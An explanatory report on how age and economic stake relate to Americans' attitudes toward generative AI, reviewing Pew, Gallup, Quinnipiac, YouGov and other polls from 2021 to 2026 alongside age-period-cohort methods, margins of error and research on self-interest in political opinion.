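# Age, economic stake and attitudes toward generative AI

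## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or code on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar kind. Many pollsters ask only about "AI", a broader term that also covers face recognition, recommendation feeds and self-driving cars. Two people who say that AI worries them may therefore be thinking of different technologies.

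Polls in 2025 and 2026 found young Americans becoming more negative about AI, and commentary on the subject often combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The age claim is that younger people are more sceptical of generative AI than older people. The stake claim is that people are optimistic about AI when they have a share in the gains. Combining them gives the explanation that young people dislike AI because they own few assets and fear for their first jobs. But rich people of every age might be keener on AI than poor people, with no difference between age groups. Or the young might be more sceptical for a reason that has little to do with money, such as having watched classmates hand in essays that a chatbot wrote. Explaining an age gap by stakes requires evidence that the young stand to gain less, and that people who stand to gain less think worse of AI because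 of it.

### Which attitude a poll measures

Pew Research Center (2026), a polling and research organisation in Washington, regularly asks Americans how they feel about the spread of AI into everyday life. The possible answers are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew rotates the order of the first two answers so that neither benefits from being listed first. The question measures the balance between excitement and concern but not the strength of either, so someone who is slightly uneasy and someone who is terrified give the same answer if neither is excited.

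Other questions ask whether AI will be good or bad for society. The answer is a sociotropic judgement, meaning a judgement about what is good or bad for the country or society as opposed to oneself. Others again ask about the effect on the respondent personally, about trust in what chatbots tell people, about emotions such as anger, or simply about use. One person can score high on some of these and low on others. Dana, an invented respondent, is 24 and writes product descriptions for an online shop:

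| What the poll asks about | Dana's answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concern and excitement | More concerned than excited | She expects convincing fakes and fewer junior jobs |
| Effect on society | Bad | The same |
| Effect on herself | Good | She finishes by three and her pay has not changed |
| Trust in answers | Low | Her chatbot keeps inventing fabric types |
| Anger | None | She thinks the change was coming anyway |
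| Use | Every day | Her employer expects it |

Dana would fit a headline about young workers embracing AI or one about young workers rejecting it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports a similar mix among real people. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, but this age group is also the most sceptical about AI's future. These group figures cannot show how many individuals resemble Dana. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports from the same survey that 49% of all adults use chatbots and 40% expect AI to hurt society. Because these shares total less than 100%, the two groups need not overlap at all.

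Whether the age claim is true depends on which question a survey asks. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026 adults under 30 were no more likely than those 65 and over to be more concerned than excited about AI, but were the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. The question about oneself is the most direct test of the stake claim, because a person can expect AI to benefit her pension greatly and still make the country worse.

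### Age, cohort and period

Suppose a poll in 2026 finds 22-year-olds gloomier about AI than 60-year-olds. The gap could be an age effect, a difference that comes from people's stage of life and fades as they grow older. Pew Research Center's 2015 guide to generational analysis gives voting as an example. Young people vote less than older people, but today's older voters also voted less when they were young. The gap could also be a cohort effect, which comes from when people were born and stays with them as they age. Americans who grew up in the Great Depression, for instance, leaned towards the Democratic Party for decades. A period effect is a change that events cause in people of all ages at about the same time, such as the fall in trust in government caused by the Watergate scandal. It creates no gap between young and old if it affects everyone equally, but it complicates comparisons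 between polls from different years.

Pollsters often group cohorts into generations: baby boomers (born 1946–1964), Gen X (1965–1980), millennials (1981–1996) and Gen Z (from 1997). These boundaries are conventions. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, starts Gen Z in 1995, so someone born in 1996 would be Gen Z rather than a millennial. He doubts that such groupings are much better justified than five-year bands. Pew Research Center announced in 2023 that it would use generational labels only where it had data on earlier generations at the same stage of life.

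That caution is needed because age equals the year of the poll minus the year of birth. In a 2026 poll, everyone who turns 22 that year was born in 2004, so there are no 22-year-olds from another cohort to compare them with. Let *a* be the change in concern that goes with each extra year of age, *p* the change with each calendar year, and *c* the change with each later year of birth. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, show that a single poll yields only *a* − *c*. If concern in that poll falls by half a point with each year of age, growing older may calm people (*a* = −0.5, *c* = 0), or later-born people may be more worried (*a* = 0, *c* = 0.5). Both explanations fit the poll, but they lead to different forecasts. If there is no period effect, today's 22-year-olds will be 19 points less concerned at age 60 under the first explanation, and as concerned as they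 are now under the second.

More polls only partly solve the problem. Following one cohort through the years gives *a* + *p*, because its members age as time passes. Comparing 22-year-olds in one year with 22-year-olds in another gives *p* + *c*. But *p* + *c* equals (*a* + *p*) − (*a* − *c*), so there are still only two independent equations for three unknowns. In Bell's illustration, the data are the same whether age, period and cohort each add one unit a year, period adds two and the others nothing, or age and cohort add two each and period nothing.

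The difficulty affects only the straight-line part of each trend, so bends and jumps still show up. McClain and Park report that concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between Pew's 2022 and 2023 polls. The obvious explanation is a period effect as chatbots spread.

Longer survey records let researchers do more to separate the effects of age, generation and year, but only with assumptions. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* fits a statistical model to nearly 60 years of American census surveys, with age on one level and generation and year on another. It estimates that 38% of people aged 23 to 38 would be married if they all had the traits of millennials, compared with 68% if they had those of the generation born before 1946. The apparent generation gap in moving house disappears in the model. Fosse and Winship criticize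 models of this type because, in their view, the results depend on assumptions that researchers often cannot test. The Pew paper recommends 50 years of data, and Pew's series on concern about AI, which began in 2021, is far shorter.

Opinion on cannabis shows the risk of inferring an effect of age from a short series. Pew's 2015 guide reports that support for legalisation among baby boomers fell from 47% in 1978 to 17% in 1990, but was back up to 50% by 2015. Gen X, whose oldest members were in their early to mid-twenties in 1990, was barely more favourable that year at 21%, which suggests that the low support reflected the mood of the period. An observer with data only up to 1990 might have concluded that people turn against the drug as they approach middle age.

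Most of the AI series are repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster puts the same question to a fresh sample each time. They show how groups change but not which individuals did. The membership of the groups changes too. Of the twelve birth years that made up the 18-to-29 group in 2026, five were still under 18 in 2021. But turnover alone is unlikely to explain the rise in that group's concern from 31% to 55%, so many young people probably changed their minds. If the seven remaining birth years had stayed at 31%, and all birth years were equally large, nearly nine in ten of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited.

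### Samples and margins of error

Pollsters draw a probability-based sample at random from the population. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers recruited online, who may not resemble the rest of the population, as PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* warns. When Pew Research Center compared three samples of each type in 2023, the opt-in samples' average error was about twice that of the probability-based samples. Not everyone selected at random agrees to take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members sampled in February 2026 responded, or 87%, but that the rate falls to 3% after accounting for people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some people more than others, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education.

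The margin of error is how far a survey result is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. At the usual 95% level, about one estimate in twenty will miss by more than the margin. For a simple random sample and an answer that about half of people give, the margin in percentage points is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents.

In a poll of 2,000 adults, 400 of them under 30, the margin of error is about 2.2 points for the whole sample and 4.9 for the under-30s. If 52% of the under-30s and 47% of the other 1,600 say they are more concerned than excited, the margin on that five-point gap is 5.5 points, because it combines the uncertainty of both groups (the square root of 4.9² + 2.45²). The gap could therefore be due to sampling error alone. A comparison of these 400 with another 400 a year later has a margin of 6.9 points.

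Real polls have somewhat wider margins of error than the simple formula gives, because their results are weighted. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that young people are among those who answer surveys less often, so estimates for them tend to rely on few respondents with large weights. In a 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), the margin for 370 adults aged 18 to 26 was 6.4 points, compared with 5.1 under the simple formula. Scaled to 400 people, that is about 6.2 points for one poll and 8.7 for the change between two. An eight-point rise in a year would be within that margin, but two such rises in a row, which McClain and Park found among adults under 30 from 2024 to 2026, would exceed it.

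### Economic stake

An economic stake is what a person stands to gain or lose in money from AI, through work, savings or prices. Cheaper goods and services would reach people of all ages, so the argument about young and old is mainly about work and savings. The labour stake is the effect on a person's present and future earnings. It is largest in an exposed occupation, a job in which AI can do a large share of the tasks, and it can be a gain or a loss depending on whether AI makes the worker more valuable or unnecessary. The financial stake comes through shares, pension funds and other assets. A retired translator whose pension fund holds technology shares has a financial stake and almost no labour stake. Her granddaughter, who has just qualified as a translator and has no savings, has a labour stake and almost no financial stake.

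Scepticism that comes from owning no assets should behave like an age effect and fade, because most people acquire assets as they get older. Scepticism that comes from a bad start at work could persist in a cohort for much longer. Neither explanation is sufficient if it applied equally in 2021, when adults under 30 were the age group least concerned about AI. Young adults owned little then too, so their prospects, the gains going to other people, or their view of either must have changed since.

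### Whether self-interest predicts opinion

The stake claim is a special case of an older idea, that people's political opinions follow their own financial interests. Political scientists have tested this idea since the 1970s and have mostly found little support for it. In *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, Kinder and Kiewiet (1979) studied individual voters in American congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. People whose finances had worsened, or who had recently been out of work, showed little tendency to vote against the party in power. Votes followed judgements about general business conditions and, more strongly, about which party could manage the economy. Those judgements reflected party loyalty and the state of the national economy, and had little to do with the voter's own economic troubles.

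Kinder and Kiewiet's *Sociotropic Politics* (1981) compared two accounts of the voter, the "pocketbook" account and the "sociotropic" account, a word they took from the psychologist Paul Meehl. They found some effect of unemployment on presidential votes, but the 1976 effect disappeared once they controlled for age, race, sex and social position.

The pattern also holds for opinions on policy, which are closer than votes to attitudes on AI. In *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980) compared the effects of people's short-term interests and what they called symbolic attitudes, such as ideology and party identification, on views about unemployment, health insurance, school busing, and law and order. Self-interest had very little effect. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) repeated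 the test on surveys from 1972 to 2004 and again found that symbolic attitudes predicted views on guaranteed jobs and health insurance much better than self-interest did. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote for Econlib (2015) that he makes his graduate students look for exceptions and that most find none or almost none.

Some of this may result from the survey method. Kramer argued in *The Ecological Fallacy Revisited* (1983) that surveys of individuals are poorly suited to detecting self-interest, because most of the differences between people's finances in a given year have nothing to do with what the government did. Surveys about AI have the same problem when they use income to measure economic stake, since a respondent's income may have dropped because of illness, divorce or a factory closure rather than AI.

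Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, argued that other researchers had hidden the effect of self-interest by counting only narrow, short-term gains, treating ordinary demographic differences as uninterpretable, and classifying the interests of a person's group as something separate. In an earlier essay for ProSocial World, *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, Weeden and Kurzban checked the claim that unemployed people are not especially supportive of help for the unemployed. Roughly three quarters of unemployed Americans thought government should guarantee the jobless a decent standard of living, compared with less than half of full-time workers. This comparison does not adjust for other differences between the two groups. But adjusting for ideology and party may remove part of the effect of self-interest, if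 people chose their party with their interests in mind.

Weeden and Kurzban would also count workers as self-interested if they have jobs, expect to lose them, and therefore want unemployment insurance to continue. This matters for young people and AI because much of their labour stake lies in jobs they do not yet have, and a study that measures only present income or employment will miss that stake.

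A sociotropic answer can also be self-interested. Lockerbie (2006), in *Economics and Politics*, found that voters weigh both their own finances and the nation's, and pointed out that Kinder and Kiewiet had never claimed that voters were altruists. *No Man is an Island* (2011) explains that people may support what they think is good for the public as an indirect way of helping themselves, since they are part of the public. A 22-year-old who tells a pollster that AI will be bad for the country may be thinking of its effect on people their own age.

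The time span a survey question covers may also matter. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* starts from a psychological theory that people think more abstractly about distant events, and predicts that material self-interest affects judgements about the near future more than those about the distant future. Pew's question about AI and jobs asks about the next 20 years. If the prediction is right, respondents' own pay should affect their answers less than it would if the question asked about next year.

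## American surveys that compare age groups

### Pew's yearly question

Pew Research Center has put its question about concern and excitement to American adults six times since November 2021, which is long enough to watch the age groups change places. McClain and Park give these percentages:

| Answer and age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
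| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| More excited than concerned, 18–29 | 25 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| 30–49 | 21 | 18 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| 50–64 | 13 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 65 and over | 11 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In 2021, concern rose with each older age group. By June 2026, concern was eight points higher among adults under 30 than among people aged 50 to 64, but four points lower than among people aged 65 and over. Adults under 30 were also nearly three times as likely as the oldest group to be mainly excited.

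Even that comparison depends on changes in both groups. In 2023 the under-30s were 17 points less concerned than the 50–64 group, and three years later they were eight points more concerned. Rising concern among the young accounts for 13 points of that 25-point swing, and falling concern in the older group accounts for the other 12. McClain and Park discuss the rise among the young but not the fall in the older group.

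Some of the difference may be due to chance. McClain and Park describe the under-30s as on a par with people in their thirties and forties and with the over-65s, so they evidently give little weight to gaps of four points. They do not say the same of the 50–64 group, but that group's figure was 52% a year earlier, and compared with that figure the under-30s would lead by only three points.

Among under-30s, the share who are mainly concerned exceeded the share who are mainly excited by 6 points in 2021, 20 in 2024 and 44 in 2026. Among over-65s, this gap rose from 32 points to 57 by 2023 and has stayed between 52 and 57 since. The oldest Americans are still the most concerned on this measure, 11 points ahead of the youngest, but the under-30s have overtaken both groups in between, which stand at 39.

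The 2021 question was slightly different. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), respondents that year first read that AI programs learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew had dropped this introduction by December 2022, and the national figure rose only from 37% to 38%. People's idea of "AI" has probably changed more than the wording has. The 2021 poll took place a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2022 poll about two weeks after.

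### Turnover and changed minds

Turnover alone is unlikely to explain the rise in concern among the under-30s since 2021. Newcomers fill five of the group's twelve birth years. If the share who were mainly concerned stayed at its 2021 level of 31% in the other seven, it would have to be 89% among the newcomers to bring the whole group to about 55%: (7 × 31 + 5 × 89) / 12 ≈ 55. The highest figure for any age group in any of Pew's six polls is 61%.

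Turnover explains even less of the recent rise. Only two birth years joined the group between 2024 and 2026, when concern rose from 39% to 55%. If everyone in those two years had been concerned and the other ten had stayed at 39%, the group would have reached only 49%. Similarly, three of the fifteen birth years in the 50 to 64 group have changed since 2023. For turnover alone to explain that group's fall from 59% to 47%, the share of concerned people among those joining would have to be slightly below zero.

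These calculations treat all birth years as equally large and assume that the people who stayed began at their group's average. Sampling error also makes them less precise. Even so, turnover is unlikely to explain the whole change, which means that many people in both groups must have changed their minds.

Newcomers to the under-30 group could still be more concerned than people a few years older. If concern among those who stayed in the group rose by 17 points, as it did in the 30–49 group, it would have reached 48%. Concern among the newcomers would then be about 65%, and a cohort effect among people who came of age with chatbots would be an obvious possible explanation. If both halves of the group are at 55%, there is no such difference. Separate figures for ages 18 to 22 and 23 to 29 would show which is true.

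Since 2024, concern has risen among the young and fallen among people aged 50 to 64, which does not fit a period effect of equal size at every age. Ageing is too slow to change a group's level of concern by 16 points in two years. Whatever changed after Pew's August 2024 poll either happened mainly to young people or affected them differently.

### The next 20 years

In February 2026 Pew asked respondents what impact AI would have over the next 20 years, first on society and then on themselves. They could answer positive, negative, equally both, or not sure. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most likely to answer negative to both questions, and that people aged 65 and over were the most likely to be unsure. The last column in each of these tables shows the negative share with "not sure" answers excluded.

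| Impact on society | Negative | Positive | Not sure | Negative, without "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 14% | 8% | 52% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 17% | 12% | 44% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 18% | 12% | 43% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 15% | 21% | 44% |

| Impact on oneself | Negative | Positive | Not sure | Negative, without "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 37% | 20% | 12% | 42% |
| 30–49 | 30% | 26% | 17% | 36% |
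| 50–64 | 28% | 24% | 19% | 35% |
| 65 and over | 28% | 17% | 29% | 39% |

Recalculation reduces the gap between the youngest and oldest groups from 13 points to about 8 for society, and from 9 to about 3 for oneself. In the original figures for society, negativity declines steadily with age, but in the recalculated ones it is about the same for everyone over 30 and higher for the under-30s. For oneself, the recalculated figures are highest among the youngest and oldest groups.

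Leaving out the unsure means assuming that, if they had to choose, they would split the same way as others their age, which may not be true. Suppose instead that a fixed proportion of the unsure, the same at every age, would give the negative answer. The gap between the young and the over-65s on harm to society would then close only if that proportion were 100%. The gap on harm to oneself would close at 53%, and above that the over-65s would be the more negative group. So the finding that young people expect more harm to society is fairly secure, but the finding that they expect more harm to themselves than the over-65s do is not. The difference between the young and people aged 30 to 64 holds up better on both questions.

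There is some evidence on which way the unsure might lean. Many of them probably know little about AI, since Gottfried and colleagues report that only 20% of people aged 65 and over had heard a lot about chatbots, against 66% of adults under 30. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey that asked people how much they knew about AI and whether it would do more good or harm in their daily lives. Among those who knew hardly anything and took a side, 73% chose harm, compared with 57% of those who knew a great deal. If Pew's unsure respondents resemble the first group, the true gap between youngest and oldest is smaller than the recalculated one.

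The "not sure" answers also help reconcile Pew's two surveys. In June the oldest Americans were at least as concerned as the youngest, but in February they were less likely to predict harm. A person who has no idea what AI will do over 20 years can consistently answer "not sure" to the forecast question and "more concerned than excited" to the other.

The answers about personal benefit fit the stake claim poorly. Only 17% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to be good for them personally, compared with 20% of the under-30s. Excluding those who were unsure, the shares were 24% for the older group and 23% for the younger. If owning shares or a funded pension were enough to make people hopeful, retired people should be more hopeful than this. They may not connect AI with their pension when a pollster asks, or may not expect to live through much of the 20 years asked about. The most hopeful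 group was aged 30 to 49, people who mostly already have careers and many working years left.

In the same survey, Pew asked chatbot users whether chatbots helped or hurt their creativity. Users who said chatbots hurt it made up 20% of all adults under 30 and 2% of those over 65. Much of that gap exists because most people over 65 do not use chatbots. Dividing by the share who do gives about 30% of users under 30 and 9% of users over 65, so young users are still about three times as likely to report harm. Slightly more young users, 38%, said chatbots helped. Gottfried and colleagues found little difference by age in answers about productivity and personal relationships.

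### Quinnipiac's results by generation

Quinnipiac University dialled random telephone numbers and interviewed 1,397 adults. It reported answers by generation, including the silent generation, born from 1928 to 1945. Its Gen Z adults, born from 1997 to 2008, covered almost exactly the same ages as Pew's 18-to-29 group. Unlike Pew, Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, so respondents could report a lot of both.

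| Answer | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby boomers | Silent generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 78% | 81% | 79% | 82% | 72% |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 35% | 41% | 36% | 34% | 20% |
| Can trust its information most or almost all of the time | 26% | 25% | 21% | 15% | 6% |
| More harm than good in daily life | 55% | 52% | 57% | 58% | 48% |
| More harm than good in education | 68% | 66% | 67% | 60% | 47% |
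| More harm than good in health care | 48% | 41% | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| Fewer job opportunities | 81% | 71% | 67% | 66% | 57% |
| Worried that AI may make own job obsolete (workers only) | 26% | 34% | 25% | 35% | – |

The poll's margin of error is 3.3 points for the whole sample. For a generation that makes up a fifth of the sample, it would be about 7.4 points, and for the gap between two such generations, about 10. The differences between Gen Z and boomers in concern and excitement are within that margin. Answers about daily life also differ little between generations, and less than they do between income brackets.

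Gen Z stands out for its pessimism about jobs. Its members are 15 percentage points more likely than boomers, and 10 points more likely than millennials, to expect AI to reduce job opportunities. Gen Z adults also trust what AI tells them somewhat more than boomers do. They seem to find the technology reasonably useful even though they expect it to shrink the job market.

As in Pew's survey, the oldest people seem less negative about AI partly because many gave no opinion. In the silent generation, 30% did not say whether AI would do good or harm in their daily lives. Of those who did, 69% said harm, compared with 60% of Gen Z. The silent generation's share of the sample is probably small, so the nine-point difference may be due to chance, but the oldest no longer seem less negative when only people who gave an opinion are counted.

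### Other polls in which the young are more negative

Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked in their regular survey on business and society whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who answered "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The national figure was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, so young adults went from ten points below it to eight points above it.

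Gallup and Pew asked different questions but found similar trends. In both series, young adults were slightly less negative in 2024 than in 2023, but their negativity then rose by 20 points in Gallup's surveys and 16 in Pew's. The rise is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one pollster's sample. It also began well after chatbots became popular, so exposure to them alone is a poor explanation unless it took a couple of years to have an effect.

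Gallup also asked how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Among young adults, the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Nationally, the share with at least some trust fell less, from 31% to 27%. Young adults are now less likely than the public as a whole to trust businesses with AI, although in Quinnipiac's poll they trust AI's answers at least as much as other generations do.

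*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026, which asked whether AI helps or hurts in six areas: privacy, job creation, the economy, people's daily lives, the respondent's own life and American competitiveness. Among voters under 30, more said it hurts than helps in all six. Voters aged 65 and over were also negative on five, but more of them said AI helps American competitiveness than hurts it, as did voters as a whole. The balance of opinion differed between the two age groups only on competitiveness, which concerns the country's position in the world rather than respondents' own prospects.

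NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters around the start of March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% a negative one. Voters aged 18 to 34 were among the groups with the most negative views, according to NBC's story, as reposted by the blog The Greek Courier (2026). Favourability is a cruder measure than a forecast of harm, but it includes dislike of AI for any reason.

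### Jobs

Quinnipiac said in the headline of its March release that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs. Other pollsters have found young people catching up with older people in pessimism, but not clearly surpassing them.

Pew asked in August 2024 and June 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years. The figures for "fewer jobs" come from McClain and Park:

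| Age | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

People under 30 moved by 12 points, more than any other age group, and ended level with the other working-age groups. People over 65, most of whom have no job to lose, stand out from the rest.

Gallup asked about a shorter period, ten years. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share who expected it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Young adults were still less pessimistic than the country as a whole (79%) and people aged 45 to 59 (84%), the most pessimistic age group.

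CBS News (2026), polling with YouGov in May, also found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect the number of jobs to fall. It suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason, since young people use it more and say they understand it better. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, saw the opposite pattern in her university's poll and remarked that the generation most familiar with AI was the least hopeful about work. Familiarity alone cannot explain both results.

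Quinnipiac, Pew and Gallup all have groups that run from 18 to about 29, so the differences between their polls do not come from how they define youth. The wording of the questions may partly explain them. Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities for people", which may make a young person think of openings for newcomers, while Pew and Gallup asked about the number of jobs in the country. A hiring freeze removes opportunities at once but reduces the number of jobs only gradually, as people leave. This explanation fits the figures, though no pollster appears to have tested it by giving both wordings to the same sample.

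Answers also depend on how personal the question is. Quinnipiac asked people with a job whether they worried that AI might make it obsolete, and 26% of Gen Z workers were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of all workers. In a May poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) asked about jobs that respondents *and their families* depend on, and 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried, compared with 51% of all adults. YouGov's question covers students, people looking for work and people who live on a parent's salary, whom Quinnipiac's question leaves out. Young people who already have a job may be no more anxious about it than older workers are. If so, young people worry mainly about jobs they do not yet hold or about someone else's job.

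### Polls that find the young more optimistic

The same YouGov poll is among the best evidence against the age claim. In it, 33% of adults under 30 were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, the highest share of any age group, compared with 19% of people aged 45 to 64. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in every age group. Adults under 30 were also the most likely to expect AI to bring economic gains that benefit everyone, with 45% calling this somewhat or very likely, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over.

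An earlier YouGov poll, from February, found a similar age pattern: younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI and to expect it to have a positive effect on the economy, although in every age group more people expected a negative effect than a positive one (YouGov, 2026). In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters, 57% of those aged 18 to 34 thought AI was good for America, compared with 41% of all voters (Napolitan News Service, *Voters Split on What AI Means for America*, 2025).

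These results are hard to reconcile with Pew's. Pew and YouGov asked nearly the same question, whether AI's long-run effect on society would be good or bad, within three months of each other. In Pew's survey, 14% of under-30s expected a positive effect, about as low a share as in any age group, and under-30s were the most likely to expect a negative one.

Differences in who was polled do not explain the conflict either. Young registered voters may differ from other young people, but the Fox News, NBC and Napolitan polls all interviewed registered voters and still disagree with each other. Timing also explains it poorly. Napolitan's poll is the oldest, and its young respondents may have become more negative since, but YouGov's May poll falls between Pew's February and June surveys.

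The sampling method fits better. Pew, Quinnipiac and Fox News started from random samples. YouGov interviews paid members of a panel that people can join online, and Napolitan's survey was also online. In Pew's comparison of the two approaches (Section 1), opt-in samples had about twice the average error. They may also be biased on this topic in particular, because young people who sign up to answer questions on a website may be more comfortable with technology than others their age, and weighting by age, race and education would not correct for that. Seven or eight polls are too few to prove the point, but they are a reason to trust the random samples more where the two kinds disagree.

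The surveys partly agree. YouGov's young respondents were more worried about the jobs they depend on, and Quinnipiac's were more trusting of AI's answers than boomers, so each type of sample contains a mix of positive and negative attitudes. Results on the pace of AI development are also mixed. Pew found almost no difference by age in February. In a late-May poll by YouGov (2026), adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to call the pace about right, whereas Fox News found in December 2025 that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want slower development.

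### The autumn of 2026

Polls since the summer suggest that the public as a whole has stopped growing more negative about AI, at least for now. In the September release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in the March release of the same title. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, and compares answers by party but not by age.

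Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. Older men were more favourable than Americans overall. This is consistent with older people having warmed to AI while the young cooled, but the finding covers only men, and an age gap among men could exist without one among women. Quinnipiac's March figures show a large difference by sex, with 42% of men and 26% of women expecting AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives.

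Overall concern in Pew's surveys was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, even though concern among young and old moved in opposite directions. Because national figures can stay flat while age groups change, the autumn polls do not show whether young people's concern has stopped rising.

The table below sorts the main questions by how the youngest respondents compare with older ones. Quinnipiac's sample of each generation is small, so a gap of less than ten points in its figures counts as level.

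| The young are … | Question | Youngest group | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More negative | AI's impact on society over 20 years will be negative | 48% | 35% at 65 and over | Gottfried and colleagues |
| More negative | Its impact on oneself will be negative | 37% | 28% at 65 and over (gap about 3 points without "not sure") | Gottfried and colleagues |
| More negative | AI does more harm than good | 47% | 39% of all adults | Gallup |
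| More negative | At least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 20% | 27% of all adults | Gallup |
| More negative | Fewer job opportunities | 81% | 66% of baby boomers | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| More negative | Worried about jobs the family depends on | 60% | 51% of all adults | YouGov |
| In between | More concerned than excited | 55% | 47% at 50–64, 59% at 65 and over | McClain and Park |
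| Level with ages 30–64 | Fewer jobs over 20 years | 73% | 72% at 50–64, 63% at 65 and over | McClain and Park |
| Level | Very or somewhat concerned | 78% | 82% of baby boomers | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Level | More harm than good in daily life | 55% | 58% of baby boomers | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Level | Worried that own job may become obsolete | 26% | 35% of baby boomers | Quinnipiac University Poll |
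| More positive | Fewer jobs over ten years | 75% | 84% at 45–59 | Gallup |
| More positive | Can trust AI's information at least most of the time | 26% | 15% of baby boomers | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| More positive | Optimistic about long-term effects on society | 33% | 19% at 45–64 | YouGov |
| More positive | AI is good for America | 57% | 41% of all voters | Napolitan News Service |

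## What young people say about AI and the reasons they give

Surveys of only young people usually include more questions about feelings and reasons than polls that compare age groups, but they cannot show whether older people feel the same way.

### The Gallup surveys of Gen Z

The most detailed of these is a survey that Gallup ran in 2025 and again in 2026 with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports on 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 who answered a web questionnaire about generative AI between 24 February and 4 March. The table gives the percentage who agreed that AI makes them feel each emotion. The 2025 percentages come from Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

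| Emotion | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | not asked | 49 | 69 | 28 |
| Anxious | about the same as 2026 | 42 | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | 18 | 59 |
| Excited | 36 | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | 38 | 2 |

The margin of error for the 2026 sample was 3.6 points. If the 2025 margin was similar, the margin for a change between the two surveys is about 5 points. The changes in excitement, hope and anger all exceed that, but the change in use does not. In 2026, 51% of Gen Z used AI at least weekly, four points more than a year earlier, according to the Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026).

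These changes did not come from one generation replacing another, because Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered the same generation a year earlier. Ageing is too slow to explain a nine-point rise in anger within a year, so most of the rise must come from that year's events.

Daily users' excitement fell by 18 points and their hope by 11, while their anger and anxiety stayed about the same. If daily users made up 22% of the sample in both years, the share of other respondents who felt angry rose from roughly 23% to 35%.

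Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest, and suggested that AI's effect on entry-level jobs may be the reason. Another possible reason is that the adults in the survey use AI less than the school pupils do (48% weekly, against 56%), and people who use it less are angrier. But that eight-point gap in use would produce a gap of only about three points in anger, even if weekly users differed from everyone else as much as daily users differ from non-users.

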